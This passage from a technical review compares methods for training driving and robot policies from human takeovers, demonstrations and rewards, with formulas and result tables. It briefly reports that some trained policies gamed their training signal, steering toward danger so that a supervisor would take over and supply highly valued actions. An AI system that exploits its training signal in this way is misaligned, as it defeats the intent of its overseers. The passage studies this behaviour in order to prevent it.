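The fraction is 1 when the two actions point the same way and −1 when they are opposites. Suppose an action is a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. If the policy chooses (0.1, 0.8) and the human brakes with (0.1, −0.8), the cost is about 1.97. If the human reacts late and the policy is already braking with (0.1, −0.6), the cost is almost zero, so the policy isn't penalized for braking before the human did. However, the formula doesn't account for the size of the actions, so a policy that brakes gently when the human brakes hard incurs little or no cost.

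Without the takeover penalty, the car learned to drive straight toward the edge of the road. Each takeover added human actions with high proxy values, so the policy gained by forcing the supervisor to step in, which is reward hacking even though the method has no reward. With a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover, the car never left its starting point. Neither car completed a test drive, though Li, Peng and Zhou ran each experiment only once.

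The full method did much better. It was tested in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new roads, with a supervisor using a steering wheel. After 50 minutes of training, the policy reached its destination in 83% of drives in unfamiliar scenes. It had about 30 collisions during training. SAC, which learned from a written reward, had about 2,800 and reached a similar success rate of 82%. Behavior cloning on an hour of human driving succeeded 1% of the time.

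### PVP: fixed labels that spread backward

HACO ranks the two actions but puts no limit on how far apart their values can grow. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, give the values fixed targets instead. (They first presented the method, PVP, in 2023.) The human's action gets a value of +1 and the rejected action gets −1. The loss is

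$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{takeovers}}\left[(Q(s,a_h)-1)^2 + (Q(s,a_n)+1)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{all steps}}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right)^2\right]$$

The second part is temporal-difference learning with the reward removed. It pulls the value of each action toward the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $s'$. This applies to every step, including those where nobody intervened, so the values learned from human labels spread to states that no human labeled.

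For example, suppose the car passes through states A and B on the ramp and then reaches C, where it starts to accelerate toward a short gap. The supervisor brakes instead. To make the numbers easy to follow, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and assume that each update fits its targets exactly:

| Update | Continue at A | Continue at B | Brake at C (human) | Accelerate at C (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
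| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 | −1 |

If the car could also stop at B, and stopping led to a state with a value of 0, the policy would now prefer to continue, even though no human compared the two actions. With PVP's own discount factor of 0.99, a label's effect shrinks more slowly and extends to much earlier states.

Only the +1 spreads to earlier steps here, because the formula takes the maximum over actions in the next state. The −1 teaches the policy not to accelerate at C, but it doesn't lower the value of the steps that brought the car there.

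The −1 for an action the human rejects cannot be used as a reward, because the car never carries out that action and learning from a reward requires knowing which state came next. When only the +1 for the human's action was used as a reward, Peng, Mo and colleagues found that the policy learned to misbehave so that the human would always be in control.

The method also includes two practical changes. Half of each training batch comes from takeovers, because the few steps that teach a short lesson, such as how to pull away at the start, would otherwise be outnumbered by the policy's own steps. The policy also doesn't add random variation to its actions. When it did, the car swerved so often that people struggled to respond. In CARLA, the random variation reduced success from 73% to 20%, and the human had to drive for nearly twice as many steps.

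### How the methods compare

Peng, Mo and colleagues recruited five students with driving licenses and let them practice before the experiments. The table shows the MetaDrive results when the supervisors used a keyboard. Success means reaching the destination.

| Method | Training steps | Steps driven by a human | Collisions in training | Success in new scenes | Collisions per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
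| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |
| HACO | 40,000 | 19,200 | 130 | 14% | 1.65 |
| IWR | 45,000 | 35,800 | 52 | 47% | 1.46 |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 5% | 1.98 |
| Behavior cloning | None | 30,000 | None | 7% | 2.17 |
| SAC, written reward | 1 million | None | 2,760 | 82% | 0.73 |
| TD3, written reward | 1 million | None | 1,740 | 70% | 0.47 |

PVP modifies TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm. When the researchers removed temporal-difference learning from PVP, its success rate fell to 22%, so much of PVP's performance comes from using temporal-difference learning to spread the labels.

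PVP's clearest advantage is in training, where it needed far fewer steps and caused far fewer collisions than reinforcement learning. Its final policy reached the destination more often than TD3's but had nearly twice as many collisions per drive. The human demonstrators averaged only 0.39.

The hand-written reward was also a weak baseline. It gave 1 point per meter of progress and subtracted about 5 for a collision, which is as lenient as many of the rewards that Knox and colleagues criticized. And a million steps is very little training compared with CaRL's 300 million. The comparison shows that a policy can learn quickly from takeovers, but not that takeovers can beat a well-designed reward with plenty of simulation.

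The results for HACO are harder to explain. Its success rate was 83% in the original paper but only 14% here. The input device accounts for some of the difference:

| Device | PVP success | HACO success | Share of PVP's steps driven by the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 81% | 36% | 26% |
| Gamepad | 92% | 0% | 19% |
| Keyboard | 86% | 14% | 37% |

People using a gamepad tend to push the stick all the way, and HACO's unlimited values reinforce these extreme actions. But HACO's original supervisors used a steering wheel, and the new result with a wheel was still less than half the original. Most of the comparison methods had only one run, and the PVP study reports the best version of each policy saved during training. Differences between supervisors could easily be as large as some of those between methods.

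PVP also worked in CARLA, where it reached 73% success after about 30 minutes, compared with 20% for cloning, 47% for HG-DAgger and 60% for IWR. However, the researchers tested it in the town where it trained. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, it learned a driving task in 16 minutes, with the human driving for only about one minute.

### HAIM-DRL: counting the cars behind

A supervisor inside the car mostly reacts to danger ahead and may not notice a line of drivers braking behind. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, added a cost for disturbing them. Their method keeps HACO's three terms and predicts how the vehicles behind would respond to the car's action, using the car-following formula IDM. The disturbance cost is

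$$C = 1 - \exp\left(-(\bar v_{\text{predicted}} - \bar v_{\text{now}})\right)$$

where $\bar v$ is the average speed of the vehicles behind. It applies only when the car's acceleration rises past a threshold.

As printed, this formula has the wrong sign for its purpose. The cost is about −1.7, effectively a bonus, if the vehicles behind are about to slow down by 1 m/s, and about 0.6 if they are about to speed up by 1 m/s. The trained car did disturb traffic less, so this is probably a misprint, but Knox and colleagues' preference-order check would catch this kind of error. The error appears in a method meant to avoid reward design, and the designer also has to choose weights for the human's preferences, the takeovers and the disturbance.

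One driver with seven years of experience supervised the training, which took about 65 minutes. HAIM-DRL succeeded in 85% of test drives, compared with 83% for HACO, and had almost the same number of training collisions. The size of the benefit to traffic is unclear because the paper gives two disturbance rates for HAIM-DRL, 0.0023 and 0.023. The second fits the paper's description of the learning curves better, and would be about 40% lower than HACO's rate of 0.038. The vehicles behind also followed IDM in the test, so the method had an accurate model of them, which it wouldn't have for human drivers.

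### Tests on physical robots

Researchers began to use PVP outside simulation in 2025. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) added a cloning loss to PVP and trained two robots from scratch: a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a four-wheeled delivery robot. Each task took about 7 minutes of human supervision within a 15-minute session.

In one task, the delivery robot had to travel down a corridor using only color and depth images. The researchers ran 20 trials of each skill:

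| Skill | Behavior cloning | Takeover training |
|---|---|---|
| Moving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |

In the other task, the robots followed a person. The Go2 succeeded in every trial, including those with sharp turns that nobody had demonstrated. The cloned policy always lost the person on those turns. Takeovers had shown the robot what to do when the person was about to leave the camera's view, which rarely happened in ordinary demonstrations.

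In the robot experiments, the researchers compared PVP only with cloning. The results therefore support correcting a robot as it practices, but they don't show whether PVP's value labels work better than cloning the corrections, as HG-DAgger does.

In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a larger vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Their method, H-DSAC, predicts a range of possible values for each action instead of a single number. Training lasted 100,000 steps, or nearly three hours at ten steps a second. Takeovers became less frequent, rose at about 50,000 steps when the researchers introduced harder traffic, and then fell again. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete its training route alone. It also drove a second route, but the paper gives no success rate or comparison for either. In MetaDrive, H-DSAC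 succeeded 83% of the time and PVP 80%, which is within the variation between runs. H-DSAC's lower collision count, 0.31 per drive against PVP's 0.65, is more impressive.

### Someone has to keep watching

Papers on takeover training usually measure human effort by the number of steps the human drives. HACO's supervisor drove for about 8,300 steps, or 14 minutes, but had to watch for all 50 minutes, ready to react at any moment. PVP's keyboard runs took 24 minutes of driving and over an hour of attention.

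Peng, Mo and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a person is paying attention throughout. They suggest doing more training in the background, or involving people only when the policy is uncertain. Their participants rated how relaxed they felt while supervising, with 5 as the best score. PVP averaged 4.7 and HACO 2.3, so a smoother policy makes the supervisor's job easier, though it may not shorten it.

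Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, try to get more from each takeover. Their method, PPL, draws the car's predicted path for the next second on the supervisor's screen, so the supervisor doesn't have to guess where the car is heading. When the supervisor steps in, PPL assumes that the human's action would also beat the policy's action in the next few predicted states. It trains on those comparisons with the loss

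$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\pi(a_h \mid \tilde s) - \beta\log\pi(a_n \mid \tilde s)\right)$$

where $\tilde s$ is a predicted state, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the policy becomes more likely to choose the human's action and less likely to choose its own. PPL also clones the human's actions.

If PPL predicts too few states, the policy learns little about the danger ahead, but if it predicts too many, the assumption that the human's correction still applies fails, because braking may be correct now and wrong half a second later. Predicting four steps ahead worked best in MetaDrive. With human supervisors, PPL reached 76% success after 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes, compared with 46% for PVP after the same number of steps. The human drove for 29% of the steps with PPL and 49% with PVP.

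Another approach is to let the machine ask for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a proxy value function to predict when a human would step in, and the machine requests help at those moments. This reduced the number of interventions in simulation. Peng, Mo and colleagues object to this general approach for real cars because a passenger who has to wait for a request isn't fully in control when the policy misses a danger.

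Recent robot systems keep the human as a backup. In *UniIntervene* (2026), when a learned module detects a worrying trend in the estimated value of the robot's actions, it overrides the policy with a recovery movement. A person takes over only if that fails. *UniIntervene++* (October 2026) trains the intervention agent alongside the policy, so that the agent also learns when to hand control back.

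### Whose driving does the car learn?

Takeover training assumes that the supervisor steps in at the right moments and then drives well. Peng, Mo and colleagues put numbers on this assumption. Let $\kappa$ be the share of steps on which the policy does something undesirable and the supervisor misses it, $\epsilon$ the human's own error rate, and $\psi$ the share of steps that the human drives. The expected discounted number of undesirable actions during training is then at most

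$$\frac{\kappa + \epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

If the supervisor misses a bad action on one step in 1,000, drives 30% of the time and makes an error on one in 100 of the steps they drive, up to 0.4% of steps are bad. At ten steps a second, that allows one bad action every 25 seconds. The bound covers only supervised training, not how the policy drives once the supervisor leaves.

The car also learns the supervisor's caution. Li, Peng and Zhou report that HACO's cars drove slowly and yielded too often at intersections, because people usually rescue a car by slowing it down. Most of the recorded human driving consists of these rescues, which aren't typical of how those people drive. HACO's success rate also depended on the style of supervision, and was only 40% when the supervisor stepped in rarely and drove for long stretches.

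Peng, Mo and colleagues concede that poor supervision can damage the policy. They propose adding a penalty to the training environment to discourage bad demonstrations, which would bring back part of the reward that the method was supposed to replace. RLIF, an earlier method that *UniIntervene++* describes, penalizes only the start of a takeover, so the supervisor has to recognize bad driving but doesn't need to know the best way to fix it. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to handle objects, assumes that corrections vary in quality, since operating a humanoid remotely is difficult even for an expert.

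Interpreting the absence of a takeover is a harder problem. Peng, Mo and colleagues treat driving without a takeover as consistent with what the human wants. But a supervisor may be distracted, or may tolerate tailgating because taking over is tiring. Suppose the car follows a truck too closely for five seconds before the supervisor brakes. PVP gives −1 to the policy's action at the moment of the takeover. The earlier tailgating gets no negative label, and it can gain value because it led to a state where the human's action is worth +1. PPL's extra comparisons don't help, because they cover the states after the takeover, not before it.

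The labels also don't record how serious a mistake was. A car that drifts toward a curb and one that heads for a pedestrian both receive −1, so takeovers, like demonstrations, are a poor basis for setting the size of a crash penalty.

Few people have taken part in these studies. HACO used one supervisor per experiment, HAIM-DRL used one driver, and PVP used five students, so nobody knows how much the results would change with older, less skilled or more impatient supervisors. Many of the other comparisons don't involve people. In their simulations, Peng, Liu and Zhou replaced the human with a policy that takes over whenever it assigns the learner's action a low probability. Cai and colleagues did something similar in most of their tests. These substitutes never get tired or look away, and each first learned to drive from a written reward over 20 million steps.

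## When do demonstrations and a reward work better together?

Takeovers and recordings contain little information about how bad a crash is, so a designer can write a reward for safety alone and use human data to train the system on the rest of the task.

### A reward for safety, recordings for everything else

In 2022, Lu and colleagues at Waymo trained a policy to maximize

$$V^{\pi} + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

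The first term is the expected return. The second is the behavior cloning objective, averaged over the $|\mathcal{D}|$ recorded steps and weighted by $\lambda$. The method is called BC-SAC because it adds behavior cloning to the SAC algorithm.

The reward covers only collisions and leaving the road:

$$R = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\ 0) + \text{clip}(d_{\text{edge}} - 1,\ -2,\ 0)$$

Here $d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in meters to the nearest vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is how far the car is inside the edge of the road, negative when it is off the road. The clip keeps the second term between −2 and 0. A car half a meter from another vehicle loses 0.5 points per step. A car with more than a meter of space on every side loses nothing, even if it is parked, so the incentive to drive has to come from the recordings.

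The cloning term and the reward both guide the policy in situations like those in the recordings. In other situations, the recordings have no examples to imitate, so the reward mainly guides the policy.

The recordings covered over 100,000 miles in San Francisco, split into ten-second scenes. A classifier ranked the scenes by how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash or nearly crash in them. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. A failure is any collision or departure from the road, and progress is the distance covered compared with the human driver's.

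| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| SAC, reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed over 38% less often than the better of the two imitation methods. Over the full set of scenes, it did no better than adversarial imitation. It also covered less distance, so some of its safety may come from slower driving. A small reward for progress made the car cover much more distance with little loss of safety, but a large one made the results worse.

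Cloning depended heavily on the choice of training scenes. When Lu and colleagues trained on only the hardest 1% of scenes, cloning's failure rate across all scenes rose from 3.6% to 6.9%, while BC-SAC's rose from 2.8% to 3.4%. Cloning has to infer what drivers care about from examples, and this training set had a tenth as many.

The policy trained on reward alone swerved and accelerated abruptly. This is a weak test of reinforcement learning, because the reward did not include progress. CaRL and GIGAFLOW, both from 2025, used rewards that did, and they drove far better without demonstrations. Still, the Waymo result shows that recordings can supply what a very simple reward leaves out.

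The other road users replayed their recorded movements, so they could not react to the car. In a sample of 40 BC-SAC failures, 15 were collisions in which a replayed road user hit the car after it had left the human driver's path. Adversarial imitation had 6 such collisions in a sample of 40 failures. Real drivers might have braked, so the failure rates may understate BC-SAC's advantage.

### Half an hour of human driving

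BC-SAC's cloning term applies only to recorded states. Another option is to train a clone first and then keep the learner's behavior close to the clone's in every state the learner reaches. Huang, Wu and Lv (2021), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving*, did this for simulated left turns and roundabouts. They used several clones, and the range of suggested actions widened where the clones disagreed, which gave the learner more freedom to explore in unfamiliar situations.

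The same idea can bring self-play closer to human driving conventions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, published in June 2026, measured how much human driving this takes. The method has two stages:

1. Train a clone on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving, then freeze it.
2. Train a new policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. It earns +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and pays a penalty for differing from the clone.

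If $\pi_H$ is the clone, the penalty is

$$0.075\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\left[\sum_a \pi_H(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_H(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\right]$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the clone yields half the time at a merge, the divergence is 0 for a policy that does the same, 0.51 for one that yields 10% of the time, and 1.61 for one that yields 1% of the time.

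The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 scenes with replayed human traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the training data lowered the rate of at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving. The remaining collisions were milder, and the car took a less hurried 64 steps on average to reach its destination, up from 38. But the car left the road in 1.4% of drives instead of 0.6%, so the share of fully successful drives stayed at about 97%.

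The effect was clearer in the 200 scenes where the car's path crossed the most other paths. The table shows the share of drives that reached the destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Training maps | No human driving | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.36 | Not reported |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 | Not reported |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | Not reported |
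| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 50,000 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

With 100 maps, a clone trained on 30 minutes of driving helped more than one trained on three hours. The researchers don't explain why, saying only that nobody fully understands how the clone's properties, such as how varied its actions are, affect the result. The three-hour clone was the better driver, succeeding in 54% of ordinary scenes compared with 37% for the 30-minute clone, so worse driving doesn't explain why it helped less.

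Chance could explain this result. The reported standard errors of about 0.01 are what 2,000 test drives alone would produce, so they apparently leave out differences between training runs. Every row uses the same two clones, so one lucky clone could account for the whole pattern, including the 30-minute clone's better results with 10, 1,000 and 10,000 maps.

With 50,000 maps the anomaly disappears, and each increase in human driving helps slightly. By then, most of the improvement has come from the variety of maps. Going from 100 to 50,000 maps without any human driving adds 0.31 to the score, compared with 0.12 for adding 30 minutes of driving at 100 maps. At 50,000 maps, 30 minutes of human driving still removes a quarter of the remaining failures, and 30 hours removes nearly half. In IDM traffic, however, 30 minutes makes no difference at 50,000 maps, perhaps because IDM vehicles don't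 follow human conventions.

The 30-minute figure also excludes some human data. Each map comes with starting positions and destinations from recorded traffic, which totals 125 hours across 50,000 nine-second scenes. The researchers argue that this information is much cheaper to collect than good demonstrations.

### Guidance from a large imitation model

SPACeR, which Chang and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces the small clone with a large imitation model trained on Waymo's recordings. This reference model takes the whole scene as input, while the policy takes only what is near its own car. The policy receives a reward of $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$ for each action, which is higher for actions that are more likely under the reference model. Training also applies a KL penalty when the policy differs from the reference model.

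These two signals sound alike, but they have different effects. SPACeR's penalty weights the actions by the policy's own probabilities, and it satisfies

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\right] + \mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

The penalty combines the likelihood reward with a bonus for varied actions, $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$. If the reference model yields 70% of the time, a policy that always yields gets the highest likelihood reward, but one that yields 70% of the time gets the smallest penalty.

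The experiments match this analysis. Chang and colleagues measured realism with Waymo's benchmark for simulated traffic, which compares simulated driving with recordings. Adding the likelihood reward to the task reward changed the realism score from 0.70 to 0.69, while adding the KL penalty raised it to 0.73. With the penalty in place, the policy no longer needed a reward for reaching its goal.

The full method scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. Its policy was about one-fiftieth the size of that model and simulated traffic nearly ten times as fast.

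The guide doesn't have to drive well. Training guided by a reference model with a realism score of only 0.64 still produced a policy that scored 0.73. In the June 2026 study, a clone that succeeded in 37% of ordinary scenes guided a policy that succeeded in 97%. Training with a reward can correct the guide's mistakes, while the guide keeps the policy close to human driving habits.

The two studies differ on whether a small clone is enough. In Chang and colleagues' tests, keeping the policy close to a small clone raised realism only from 0.710 to 0.716. The June 2026 study reports an increase from 0.680 to 0.725 with half an hour of driving. That study used 20 times as many training steps, which may explain part of the difference.

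### Three ways to combine them on a robot

Robots that handle objects need demonstrations for another reason. With a reward only for success, a robot that never succeeds by chance has nothing to learn from. Researchers combine the two sources in three main ways:

- **Start from demonstrations.** The robot clones an expert and then improves by practice.
- **Keep demonstrations in the training data.** Every update uses some recorded successes alongside the robot's own attempts.
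- **Add corrections.** A person takes over when the robot gets stuck, and a success signal still judges the result.

Huang and colleagues point out difficulties with the first two approaches. Starting from a clone often works poorly with algorithms such as SAC, which encourage random actions early in training. Keeping demonstrations in the data requires a reward for every recorded step. With a success signal, these rewards are easy to assign, because the last step of a successful demonstration gets 1 and every earlier step gets 0.

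*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called HIL-SERL that uses the second and third ways. An operator first spends about five minutes collecting examples of success and failure, which train a classifier to recognize success from camera images. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practice. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and later corrections, and half from practice.

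In HIL-SERL, the human shows the robot a way to succeed, and the robot can then find a better one. The takeover methods that use no reward instead treat the human's action as the right answer. Because discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one, a robot trained with HIL-SERL also learns to work faster.

Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training. Across tasks such as assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt, HIL-SERL succeeded in every test, compared with an average of 49.7% for imitation. It took 5.4 seconds per task on average, compared with 9.6. For most tasks, the imitation baseline was HG-DAgger with the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections, so the gap doesn't come from extra human help. (A hundred successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.)

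Three tasks show what each ingredient adds:

| Task | Imitation | Reward, no human data | Reward and 200 demonstrations | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 41% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A reward alone never worked. For the first two tasks, even ten times the usual number of demonstrations couldn't replace corrections. Demonstrations and a reward were enough for flipping an object, which happens too quickly for a person to intervene usefully.

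Corrections can also mislead the robot. Luo and colleagues warn operators not to repeatedly take over for long stretches that end in success. Doing so makes the robot's value estimates too high, because it learns to expect success from positions where the human, not the robot, succeeded.

### Improving a pretrained robot

Physical Intelligence uses all three ways in a much larger model. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, began with a vision-language-action model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tuned it on demonstrations of each task. The robot then practiced. People labeled each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took over. The reward is

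$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

A second network learns to predict the return from each moment. For a successful attempt, the return is minus the number of steps left. The system uses these predictions to judge each action by its advantage, meaning how much better things went than expected. Suppose the network predicts that folding a shirt will take 1,000 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The robot has saved 50 steps, so the advantage is +50. If the robot fumbles and the prediction is still 1,000 after those 50 steps, the advantage is −50.

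The policy then trains on all the data, with each action labeled "positive" if its advantage passes a threshold and "negative" if not. When the robot is working, the policy receives the "positive" label as an input and produces the better kind of action. This lets the policy learn from failures without copying them. The system always labels human corrections positive, which assumes that the operator corrects well.

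Practice and corrections more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. T-shirt folding became 50% faster after two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often led to mistakes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

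Amin and colleagues conclude that corrections mainly fix large mistakes. An operator who takes over disrupts the robot's movement, operators vary in quality, and a brief correction can't teach the robot to work faster overall. The reward can teach speed because it subtracts a point for every step, but the designer still has to choose $C_{\text{fail}}$, which determines how much time the robot should spend to avoid a failure.

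Later systems build on both designs. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the $\pi^*_{0.6}$ method to a humanoid for shops, and also treats every correction as good. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each task with 20 demonstrations and continues with practice and corrections, as HIL-SERL does, but changes how the value network learns from the human's actions. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticizes recent methods of this kind for using reinforcement learning for the entire task instead of treating its stages separately.

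### Using one demonstration to measure progress

A success signal is little help when success almost never happens. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, turn a single demonstration into a reward for partial progress:

1. Cut the demonstration into short clips and number them from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.
2. Compare the robot's last few camera frames with every clip, using a network trained on ordinary videos.
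3. Take the number of the best match as the robot's progress, but only if the match is close enough to trust.
4. Give 1 point whenever progress passes its previous maximum.

The robot can pause, recover or move at a different speed from the demonstrator without losing reward. It also can't collect points by repeating a step, as it could if it were rewarded for being nearly finished. However, every advance earns 1 point regardless of its size, so a robot that advances gradually can earn more than one that skips ahead.

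The researchers used this reward to improve the pretrained model π0 on a real two-armed robot. The table shows successes in 30 tests after 90 practice attempts. RoboMeter is another learned progress reward, based on a large vision-language model.

| Task | Before practice | Success signal only | RoboMeter | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
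| Handing over an object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Folding clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM helped most with folding clothes, where the robot rarely completed all three stages by chance. But an unreliable progress reward can be worse than none. On the hand-over task, RoboMeter led to 5 successes, compared with 14 for the success signal alone.

The confidence check seems to matter for the same reason. In one pair of clothes-folding attempts, the failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one when the check was used, and nearly twice as much when it was removed. One pair doesn't show how often this happens, but removing the check also worsened training in simulation. Like other camera-based rewards, RARM can miss a weak grip, and it may confuse repeated stages that look alike.

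### Which source helps where

In common situations, imitation alone usually achieves most of the possible performance. HG-DAgger clipped a cable into place 95% of the time, so adding a reward could raise its success rate by at most five percentage points. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, $\pi^*_{0.6}$ was close to its maximum success rate on T-shirts, and practice mainly made it faster.

Adding a reward helps more in rare or difficult situations, provided the policy trains on them. HG-DAgger fitted the timing belt in only 2% of tests, while HIL-SERL succeeded in all of them. With the same reward, BC-SAC failed on 3.7% of the hardest 1% of scenes when it trained on all scenes, and on 2.6% when it trained on the hardest 10%. The June 2026 researchers suspect that their policies still struggle in busy traffic because the short training scenes contain too few close encounters.

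Human data is a more practical source of human-like behavior than hand-written reward terms. GIGAFLOW needed many such terms to produce careful driving. The June 2026 study used a reward that scored only three simple outcomes, and adding half an hour of human driving data cut the average distance between the car and the human's recorded position from 14.1 to 5.9 meters.

The best mixture therefore depends on what data a team has. With thousands of hours of ordinary driving, a vehicle can learn most of the task by imitation, and a small reward can cover the dangers missing from the recordings. With half an hour of driving and a fast simulator, it has to learn the skill through practice, and the recordings are more useful as a guide to style. A team with one demonstration and a real robot may do best to use the demonstration to measure progress.

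Designers still set the balance between demonstrations and reward largely by trial and error. Lu and colleagues tried different settings and chose one cloning update for every eight reinforcement learning updates, while the June 2026 study used a fixed penalty weight of 0.075. Adding a reward to cloning doesn't always give the best result. On nuPlan, a mixture of cloning and safety rewards did worse than DriveMLP's reward for staying close to the human's path.
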